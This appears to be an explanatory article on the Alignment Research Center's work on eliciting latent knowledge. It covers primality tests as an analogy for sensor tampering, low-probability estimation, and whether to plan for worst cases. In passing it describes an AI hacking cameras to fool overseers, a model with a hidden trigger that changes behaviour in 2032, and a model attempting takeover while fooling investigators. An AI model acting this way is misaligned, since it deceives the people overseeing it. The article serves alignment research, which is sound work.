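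But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a, because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers. A number can pass because it is prime or because of a coincidence among its factors, just as a camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody hacked the camera. Carmichael numbers are rare, but a search for numbers that pass and also have some property uncommon among primes could find many of them. A planner that searches for good-looking videos could likewise find ones from hacked cameras.

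Mathematicians have better tests, such as the Rabin–Miller test, which keeps halving the exponent. Both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, that remainder would have to be 1 or 560, so the test shows that it is composite. But people knew Fermat's test long before this one, and ARC sees no automatic way to get from Fermat's test to Rabin–Miller. A network might similarly learn to predict videos of diamonds without anyone being able to learn the test that separates real diamonds from hacks.

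If no efficient test existed, no loss function could train an honest reporter and interpretability would not help. This hard case would best support the claim that no method can work. The thief would still get the diamond, so ARC warns against taking comfort in the argument that such a predictor doesn't *know* about the hack and ELK therefore hasn't failed.

ARC knew of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms lacked an efficient test. It still put the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true and rules out sensor tampering. A failure to find counterexamples is weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, especially when nobody has defined "different mechanisms". ARC also considered three fallbacks:

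- make tampering with the sensors harder than doing the task properly
- make tampering impossible except on purpose, and detect the purpose
- verify that the AI understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

According to *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC's plan had three parts: define explanations mathematically, find explanations that are specific enough, and check whether an explanation covers a new case. ARC thought the second part was the most likely to fail, and has since concentrated on related problems. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes a shift to the "matching sampling principle". The visitor had found ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models.

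Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states the principle that for any network design, there should be a method that estimates a network's average behaviour from its structure. On average over random networks, the method should do at least as well as running the network on sample inputs. It must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

Random testing can miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will find no failure 99.9% of the time. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that never suggest that year would miss the change in behavior, but examining the model's internals might reveal it.

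ARC has a method that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, and has opened a public contest to improve on such methods. Trained networks are harder, and Christiano (2026), ARC's returning executive director, said in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* that the organisation can't yet fully explain even the simplest ones. ARC's test cases include a network with 432 parameters.

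ARC also plans to watch networks while they train, because ELK may be unsolvable from the finished network alone. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a finished predictor were scrambled like this, no practical reporter could learn more from its internals than from its behaviour. Every method that starts from the finished network would fail, but one that recorded each structure as training created it might still work. Nothing suggests that ordinary training scrambles networks this way, so the case mainly shows that methods using only the finished network can't be guaranteed to work.

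*A Mike's-Eye View* lists detecting unusual causes as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture. Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define a loss in terms of the causes of what they observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

The postponed problem is close to ELK. Christiano says that ARC's tools would never report that a model is trying to take over. They might instead estimate the chance that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a takeover attempt began. But it would stay low if the model could fool the investigators too. Developers would then have to examine what caused the evidence as well as the evidence itself, as the vault's owners had to from the start.

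Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks good explanations of networks very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical.

### Whether to plan for the worst case

Given these low odds, it is unclear whether a worst-case standard is worth keeping. A participant in the online discussion *how are you dealing with ontology identification* compares the hard cases to impossibility results. "No free lunch" theorems show that no learning method beats the others on every possible problem, but machine learning works. Many problems that are intractable in the worst case are easy on average. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can answer any interesting question about behaviour for every program, but programmers still check particular programs. Every successful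 method gets around such results, and thinking about them has rarely helped anyone build one.

The comparison is partly fair. An ordinary predictor may well be easier to translate than the worst one, and training on easy questions may be enough. But people know that learning succeeds despite the theorems because they have checked the results many times. In ELK, nobody can check the answers that matter, so success on easy questions gives much less reassurance.

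ARC originally justified the standard by saying that it speeds up research and guards against methods that suddenly stop working as AI improves. Christiano now estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup for that outcome. On this view, the hard cases are worth working on even if they are unlikely, because most other researchers are already working on the likely ones.

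The standard is less useful for choosing what to deploy, because it gives the same verdict on a method that fails only for scrambled networks and one that fails whenever a thief hacks a camera. Developers who must choose between them need to know how common each kind of failure is, which they can't work out with pen and paper. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The primality example did make one difficulty clearer, and it suggests a modest experiment. Researchers could look for an automatic method that starts from Fermat's test and finds a test that correctly classifies 561 as composite. ARC wrote that success here would make it meaningfully more optimistic that different mechanisms can be told apart.
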